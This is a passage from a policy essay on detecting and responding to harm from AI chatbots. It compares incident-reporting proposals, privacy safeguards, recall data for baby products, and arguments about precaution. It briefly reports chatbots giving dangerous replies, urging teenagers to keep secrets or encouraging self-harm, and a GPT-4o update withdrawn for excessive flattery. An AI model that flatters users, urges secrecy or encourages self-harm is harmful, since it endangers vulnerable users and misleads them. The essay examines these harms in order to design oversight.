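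Someone investigating harm from an AI product would need the whole conversation history, the exact version of the model, its safety settings and a record of recent changes. The company would have to keep a working copy of the model in case it was later replaced. Investigators could then replay the conversation many times to see how often the dangerous reply appeared, because a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time. A reply that appeared in 300 of 1,000 replays would be much more likely to reach other users in similar conversations than one that appeared once.

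Replays can show what the chatbot tends to do, but not whether it caused an injury. Reviewers of drug reports check whether the problem began after the patient took the drug, whether it eased when the patient stopped, and whether anything else explains it. Suppose a 15-year-old with no history of self-harm starts cutting after weeks of chatbot use, stops when the parents remove the app, and relapses when it returns. That pattern would be stronger evidence than a single change, though a quarrel at school could have started, stopped and resumed at the same times. When a child has died, reviewers cannot observe whether the self-harm eases once the chatbot is removed.

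A surveillance system can work with weaker evidence than a court needs to decide whether a chatbot caused one child's injury. Investigators could grade the causal link in each case as probable, possible or unlikely. Ten cases graded as possible that share an unusual feature, such as a chatbot urging secrecy, might justify a temporary fix even if no single family could win a lawsuit. The grades would still depend on judgment, and Cutroneo and colleagues note that this kind of review has no gold standard.

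### Publication and privacy

Parents need to know about a hazard early, but raw reports are easy to misread. Cutroneo and colleagues complain that more and more studies treat disproportionate reporting as proof that a drug causes harm. Something similar has already happened with AI. Abraham and colleagues describe a blog post by the AI Incident Database stating that deepfake fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, a *Guardian* headline attributed a similar claim to a "study".

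An agency could publish counts, exposure figures and its own assessment together, and update them on a fixed schedule. It would have to leave out details of suicide methods, which can encourage imitation. Researchers would need more detail than the public. The US database of drug side effects is open online, but the written accounts of individual cases are not, and researchers may have to request them under freedom of information law. Reviewers often need those accounts to judge whether the drug was responsible.

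Privacy is a harder problem for chatbots than for most products, because the evidence consists of things people may have told nobody else. Removing names doesn't fully solve it, because a conversation may mention a school, an illness and a divorce, which together could identify a child. If teenagers believed that officials read their messages, some would stop confiding in a chatbot that might have directed them to help. The dispute over NEISS-R has shown how quickly a demand for identifiable records can turn hospitals and legislators against a surveillance project.

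A less intrusive system would leave conversations with the operator and send only counts to the agency. Approved reviewers could examine samples on the operator's computers without taking copies. Investigators would get a full conversation only with the consent of the user or family, or under a court order. To measure the overlap between their records, hospitals and crisis lines could use a shared secret key to convert each name and birthdate into a code, which analysts could match without seeing the names. Small errors in a name would prevent some matches, and anyone who obtained the key could test likely names against the codes.

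### Protecting the people who report

Companies and employees have different reasons not to report incidents. Companies fear lawsuits, so voluntary reporting systems often give reporters some legal protection. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in court.

Such protection could also help a company hide evidence from an injured family. The law could reduce this risk by protecting the report but not the underlying records. If an operator told the agency that its crisis detector had failed, a family's lawyer could not use that report but could still obtain the conversation, the automated flags and the engineers' emails. Companies would still have a reason to write fewer emails, so the law would also have to specify which records they must keep.

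Employees fear losing their jobs if they report dangers. Bommasani and colleagues note that whistleblower laws often protect people who report violations of the law, but a company can take a serious risk without breaking any. An engineer who saw a sharp rise in dangerous replies might therefore have no protection if they told the government. Extending protection to contractors and to good-faith reports of danger would help close this gap, though companies would have to set up more reporting channels.

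### How the main proposals differ

Wei and Heim's framework for designing a reporting system covers seven choices: the goal, who sends and receives reports, which types of incident count, whether to include near misses, whether reporting is mandatory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report. They warn that one system rarely serves both learning and accountability well. For example, a pilot is unlikely to admit a mistake to an agency that might impose a fine. They suggest that a government with both goals may need separate systems.

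Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposes a hybrid system in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. Companies would have to report certain incidents, others could report voluntarily, and members of the public and journalists would have their own channel. One national standard would set minimum requirements for every agency, and an independent board would investigate the most significant incidents.

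In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) prefer a confidential, voluntary hub modeled partly on ASRS. Reporters could reveal their identity only to the hub's staff, and those who let the hub share a redacted version of their report would get better access to other people's reports. The hub would cost an estimated $10 million to $25 million a year, compared with about $9.4 million for NEISS.

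Abraham and colleagues take their approach from public health agencies, which had to make decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic with incomplete case counts. They divide the life of a harm into six phases:

1. No recorded cases
2. Rare cases
3. Rapid growth without effective controls
4. A steady, high rate without effective controls
5. A steady but lower rate, with controls working
6. Rare cases, with controls working

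Each phase calls for a different response, from watching for early warnings to mandatory reports and audits. The researchers first tried to assign the phases with software. For self-driving cars, the phases it assigned from news-based data matched those from official collision reports in 15.3 percent of months, compared with the 9.7 percent expected by chance. They therefore recommend that expert panels assign the phases instead. Their demonstration of expert judgment is fairly weak evidence, because they applied it to past events whose outcome they already knew. For self-harm linked to chatbots, a panel today would struggle to choose between the second and third phases, because nobody knows how often it occurs.

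| Proposal | Must companies report? | Who would run it? | What would the public see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET's hybrid | Yes, for certain incidents | An independent outside body, with a separate investigation board | Lessons from investigations |
| Croxton and colleagues' hub | No | Probably NIST, the federal standards agency | Some data, often less detailed than the government's |
| Gailmard and colleagues' tiers | Yes, for severe events at first | Existing agencies where possible | Depends on the agency |
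| Abraham and colleagues' phases | They call for standard mandatory disclosure | Expert panels | A declared phase for each type of harm |

The proposals differ most over whether companies should have to report. The case for a voluntary system depends heavily on ASRS, but when the Federal Railroad Administration set up a confidential program modeled on it, also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 railroad companies took part. AI companies may behave more like the railroads than the airlines, because they compete fiercely and have almost no labor unions, which help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programs.

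Mandatory reporting has a better record for serious harm. By one estimate, device manufacturers legally required to report supply 90 percent of the reports in the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) MedWatch system. Wei and Heim also cite a study finding that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10 percent.

But a mandate doesn't guarantee compliance. Bommasani and colleagues point to low reporting of vaccine reactions even where the law requires it. The most promising combination seems to be a legal duty to report deaths and serious injuries, with penalties for not reporting, and a separate confidential channel for near misses.

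### Who could run it

An agency that detects a harm also needs someone who can stop it. Abraham and colleagues contrast two cases. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company suspended its self-driving program and regulators investigated. Deepfake software, however, had already spread in thousands of copies, so no regulator could recall it. The largest chatbots resemble the cars because each has an operator that can change or withdraw it. A companion chatbot built on a freely downloadable model and run on a teenager's own computer is more like the deepfake software.

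The CPSC has the most relevant experience with children's injuries, but its authority over chatbots is doubtful and it has lost staff. Robusto's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* argues for NIST because it runs a national database of software flaws and works closely with industry without regulating it. Those are good qualifications for collecting reports of near misses, but NIST has much less experience with suicidal children and no power to order an operator to fix its chatbot.

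The FDA already collects reports of harm from drugs and medical devices, and its staff know how to look for signs of new risks in them. But companies usually sell companion chatbots as entertainment or general assistants, and as of May 2026 the agency had not approved any AI chatbot to treat a mental health disorder. The FTC can order companies to answer questions, as it did in September 2025, and can act against deceptive safety claims. It could plausibly receive mandatory reports, but companies would be reluctant to voluntarily report near misses to an agency that might sue them.

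Gailmard and colleagues propose extending existing reporting systems where possible and having agencies refer cases to one another, perhaps through a central AI office. This would avoid starting from scratch, but spreading reporting across agencies can lead to duplication. In cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have created at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate each other. The agencies may also lack the money. The federal AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, had a budget of $10 million in fiscal 2024.

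In one workable division, the FTC would collect mandatory reports and usage figures, NIST would collect confidential reports of near misses, and an independent board would investigate. A health agency would combine data from hospitals, poison centers and crisis lines. Congress would have to require a shared case definition and fund staff to link the records. Otherwise, each agency could have a few puzzling cases and no reason to connect them.

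California could start sooner. Its attorney general must set up a complaint system by 2028 and will receive audit summaries, but the legislature would have to require operators to report deaths and serious injuries to the state. The legislature could also restore public access to incident summaries, which it removed from Adam's Law. A state system would probably be too small to detect the rarest harms, but it could test the case definition and privacy rules before Congress chose a national design.

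## The costs of acting late and of acting early

Even with good surveillance, officials must decide how much evidence to wait for. Waiting makes them less likely to restrict a product that is harmless or useful, but more likely to leave a harmful one on sale.

Pacific Legal Foundation's *Paternalism and Product Safety* argues that agencies have a reason to be too strict. The foundation, which sues the government over what it considers overreach, says the CPSC gets little publicity for removing a safe product but would face scrutiny if it left a product on sale and a baby later died. That pressure is probably real, but the agency's record suggests other pressures can outweigh it. The CPSC took years to publicly name the Rock 'n Play and withdrew four proposed safety rules on one day in 2025.

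### How harm adds up during a delay

A simple formula gives the cost of the first mistake:

harm during the delay = users × rate of harm × detection lag

The table applies it to a slow-selling baby lounger and a popular chatbot. All the numbers are invented, including the rates of harm.

| Product | Users at any one time | Serious injuries per million users a year | Detection lag | Injuries before detection |
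|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lounger | 20,000 | 100 | 5 years | 10 |
| Chatbot | 500 million | 1 | 5 years | 2,500 |
| Chatbot | 500 million | 1 | 6 months | 250 |
| Chatbot | 500 million | 1 | 1 week | About 10 |

The chatbot is 100 times safer per user, but an agency would have to recognize the harm within a week to keep injuries down to the lounger's five-year total. Injuries would continue at the same rate while the agency decided what to do.

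Harm should also be easier to notice when a product has many users. Suppose an agency recognizes a hazard after five reports, and half of all injuries are reported. The agency would then recognize either hazard after ten injuries, which would take five years for the lounger and about a week for the chatbot. But if only one chatbot injury in 100 is reported, because people don't connect the others with the chatbot, the agency would recognize the hazard only after 500 injuries, or a year.

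Officials may also have to decide whether to act when they know of only a small share of the deaths that will eventually be counted. Roughly 70 Rock 'n Play deaths came to light only after the 2019 recall, and perhaps 60 of them had already happened by then, although CPSC's *Fisher-Price Reannounces Recall of 4.7 Million Rock 'n Play Sleepers* notes that the company could not confirm the circumstances or the product in some of the reports.

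### Recalls compared with software updates

Injuries can continue after a company announces a recall, because the product may stay in the home. For CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop* (2017), staff analyzed 865 closed cases involving product defects from fiscal 2013 to 2016. Companies had refunded, replaced or repaired about 65 percent of all units, but this included stock still in warehouses and shops. The rates for products that had reached consumers were much lower.

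| Recalls | Consumers' units corrected |
|---|---|
| All | About 6% |
| Products under $20 | 4% |
| Products costing $10,000 or more | About 32% |
| Announced by press release | 6% |
| Company could contact nearly all owners directly | About 50% |

In three of the cases, people died after the recall announcement. *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) made better direct notice a priority for the agency. Direct notice probably helps, but the difference between 6 and 50 percent may exaggerate its effect, because the recalls with very high response rates included personal emergency alarms, whose owners had an obvious reason to want a working one.

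Correction rates may be somewhat higher for children's products. Kids In Danger's *Recall Reality* (2024) found that companies had corrected an average of 22 percent of the units held by consumers in recalls from 2022. However, only 34 of the 96 reports the charity requested were usable. Another 23 had redactions under section 6(b), including the report on a recall of 2.2 million baby rockers.

Charles Samuels, a lawyer at the firm Mintz Levin, told the CPSC workshop that the agency was using the wrong measure. The agency divides the number of corrected products by the number sold, even though owners may have thrown many of them away. If a company sold 100,000 loungers and corrected 6,000, the rate is 6 percent. But if families had already discarded 60,000, the company corrected 15 percent of those that remained. GAO made a similar criticism, noting that people may throw away a cheap product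 when it is recalled.

Samuels is right about the measure, and Kids In Danger goes too far in concluding that 78 percent of recalled children's products remain with consumers. But recalls don't look very effective even by a better measure. In a study of 32 recalls, CPSC found that about 25 percent of the people believed to still be using the product contacted the company. The number of products made safe by recalls in 2025 is therefore lower than the roughly 26 million that CPSC counts as recalled.

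A chatbot's operator can prevent many more injuries with an update than with a recall. If the invented chatbot above causes 500 injuries a year, a complete fix sent to every user within a day of detection would allow only one or two more. A recall that reached 25 percent of users would leave 375 a year. This difference is a good argument for reacting to harm instead of trying to predict it, provided that someone detects the harm quickly.

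But updates can spread faults just as fast. The Rock 'n Play took almost ten years to reach 4.7 million buyers, while a faulty chatbot update could reach 500 million people overnight. In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing a GPT-4o update within days of releasing it because it had made the model excessively flattering, which users could see in their own conversations. A change that made teenagers slightly more dependent on the chatbot over a school year would be much harder to spot, and the company might have replaced the model several times before anyone noticed.

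### The case for waiting

*The Social Control of Technology* (Collingridge, 1980) describes a "dilemma of control". When a technology is new, society can still change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Some writers therefore call for early regulation. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) criticizes such calls, including one to regulate AI "early and often". The first half of the dilemma supports this criticism, because an early rule may target the wrong danger. Legislators who wrote chatbot rules before companion apps became popular might have worried about factual errors in homework and overlooked romantic role-play.

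Collingridge recommended decisions that people could reverse once they found a mistake, rather than simply waiting or trying harder to predict. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars often cite the dilemma but neglect his remedies, such as keeping alternative technologies available. A chatbot's operator can easily reverse an update if it has kept the old model, but a child's attachment to the chatbot is harder to reverse, and suddenly withdrawing a companion chatbot from a dependent teenager might itself do harm.

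The dilemma is also weaker for some hazards than for others. Parson argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that regulators cope well with a new technology if it causes harm in a familiar way. A toy that tells a five-year-old where to find matches is an example. Parson thinks risks are harder to manage when they depend on how people respond to a technology, as with the effects of smartphones on adolescents. Emotional dependence on a chatbot seems to be this kind of risk, so an early rule against it is more likely to be poorly targeted.

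Restrictions can also cause harm. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) criticizes the strong form of that principle, which requires regulation of a possible danger even when the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Lengthy drug trials, for example, keep dangerous medicines off the market but also delay medicines that would save lives. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. Sunstein argues that because both action and inaction carry risks, the strong principle forbids both and gives no guidance.

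A teenager who loses access to a major chatbot might switch to a smaller app with weaker safeguards, or have nobody to talk to late at night. Suppose, using a rate that is also invented, that chatbots persuade one teenager in 100,000 each year to get help before a serious self-injury. Among 20 million teenagers, a four-year ban would then lead to 800 injuries. Many young people ask chatbots for mental health advice, but that doesn't show that the advice helps them, and the evidence that chatbots prevent self-harm is at least as thin as the evidence that they cause it.

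### The Pacific Legal Foundation on nursery products

The Pacific Legal Foundation applies similar reasoning to products for babies. Using CPSC reports, it attributes an average of 82 percent of crib deaths between 2002 and 2021 to misuse, such as adding soft bedding, and 18 percent to defects. It argues that banning a product can lead parents to use riskier substitutes, make them less careful and discourage small companies from developing new products. It prefers that the CPSC spend more on educating parents.

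The foundation's main example is the Podster, an infant lounger made by its client Leachco. Leachco had sold 180,000 Podsters since 2009 by the time the CPSC sought a recall over three deaths. The foundation says all three involved uses that the product's warnings prohibited, such as leaving a baby unsupervised in a crib with the lounger. An administrative judge ruled for Leachco in July 2024, and the agency's enforcement lawyers appealed to the commissioners.

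The three Podster deaths amount to one for every 60,000 Podsters, and the Rock 'n Play's total of about 100 amounts to one for every 47,000 sold. The Podster's lower death count mostly reflects its lower sales, so it is a weak argument against a recall.

However, about 3,700 American babies died suddenly and unexpectedly in 2022, roughly one for every 1,000 births. At that rate, about 180 of 180,000 babies would die this way even if the lounger were harmless, and a few might be in it at the time. Death counts alone cannot show that either product was dangerous. Erin Mannen's tests of inclined sleepers greatly strengthened the case against the Rock 'n Play.

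The foundation's split between misuse and defects is of limited use, because exhausted parents will predictably let babies sleep in soft, comfortable products, and a designer can plan for that. The share of crib deaths the foundation attributes to defects also fell from 38 percent in 2004–2006 to 9 percent in 2019–2021, possibly in part because of regulation. The foundation replies that crib recalls peaked after this decline began. Its own figures also give little reason to rely on education alone. Deaths associated with nursery products rose by 92 percent relative to the US population over roughly the same two decades, despite years of official advice to keep babies' beds bare.

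OpenAI made a similar argument about misuse when it said Adam Raine had broken its terms of use. But a company that offers the public a sympathetic-sounding chatbot can expect some distressed teenagers to confide in the chatbot.

### Irreversible harm and children's judgment

Acting early and acting late are not always equally risky. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution-Bashing* makes this point about oil drilling, where saving energy could avoid some of the danger at little risk. Chatbot rules also vary in risk: 12-year-olds would probably lose very little if romantic role-play were turned off for them, while banning every chatbot for everyone under 18 could do a great deal of harm.

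Sunstein also accepts precaution against some irreversible harms. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) recommends that regulators who lack information buy an "option" to prevent such harm later. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) describes this as a premium for freezing the current situation while new information comes in. Pausing a new chatbot feature could prevent a death, which is irreversible, and the company could still release the feature later. The premium is whatever users lose during the pause.

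Suppose a feature would cause 400 serious injuries in its first year if it is harmful and prevent 100 if it is helpful. Officials will know which after a year, either from a trial during a pause or from experience after release. The pause is worthwhile if the chance that the feature is harmful exceeds 20 percent. At 20 percent, the expected injuries a pause would avoid equal those it would fail to prevent (0.2 × 400 = 0.8 × 100). But if nobody runs the trial, officials will end the pause knowing no more than they did at the start.

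Robert Adler, the former CPSC commissioner, told The Regulatory Review that children are "involuntary risk-takers" who deserve extra protection even when a strict economic analysis favors doing nothing. He added that such analyses often overstate costs, which tend to fall as manufacturers get better at making the safer product. The argument for extra protection is strongest for young children, since a five-year-old can't judge whether a toy's affection is real. It is weaker for a 17-year-old, who can understand some of the risks and may lose more from a ban.

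### Rules between waiting and a ban

Sunstein suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify research, stronger evidence might justify public disclosure, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. Parson adds that if officials must act before they know much, they need to be able to tighten or loosen the rules later.

A temporary limit, such as California's four-year ban on AI toys, needs someone with a duty and a budget to gather evidence before it ends. They also need a way to gather it while the product is off the market, such as supervised trials with families who agree to take part. The law should state what happens if the evidence is still unclear, because a lack of research benefits companies if the limit lapses and opponents of the product if it renews automatically.

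In a staged release, an operator gives an update to a small share of its users first. If the operator has 500 million users, a trial with 1 percent of them would reach 5 million people. If the update causes one serious injury per million users a year, a month's trial would cause 0.4 injuries on average, compared with 42 if everyone had received it. But the trial would have about a 66 percent chance of producing no injuries, so the operator could easily miss the problem.

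Reviewers would therefore have to look for warning signs that are more common than injuries. If one user in 10,000 received a dangerous reply during the month, there would be 500 cases to find. The operator would need to choose the trial users at random, include teenagers under closer supervision, and compare the trial group with users of the old model. It would also have to be willing to cancel the update. Even then, a month's trial would miss dependence that grows slowly.

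A law could specify in advance what would trigger action. For example, it could require an operator to switch off long conversations for minors if more than a fixed share of sampled replies encouraged self-harm. This could prevent a repeat of the CPSC's long delay over off-highway vehicles. The trigger would need a clear measure, a body with the power to enforce it, and a test for turning the feature back on.

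The trigger would also need protection against false alarms. If reviewers check weekly and each check has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, they will get two or three a year. Requiring two bad weeks in a row would cut that to about one every eight years, if the errors in different weeks are unrelated, but a real problem would continue for an extra week. Outside reviewers should choose the sample of conversations, because an operator that chose its own could avoid the trigger by leaving out the worst ones.
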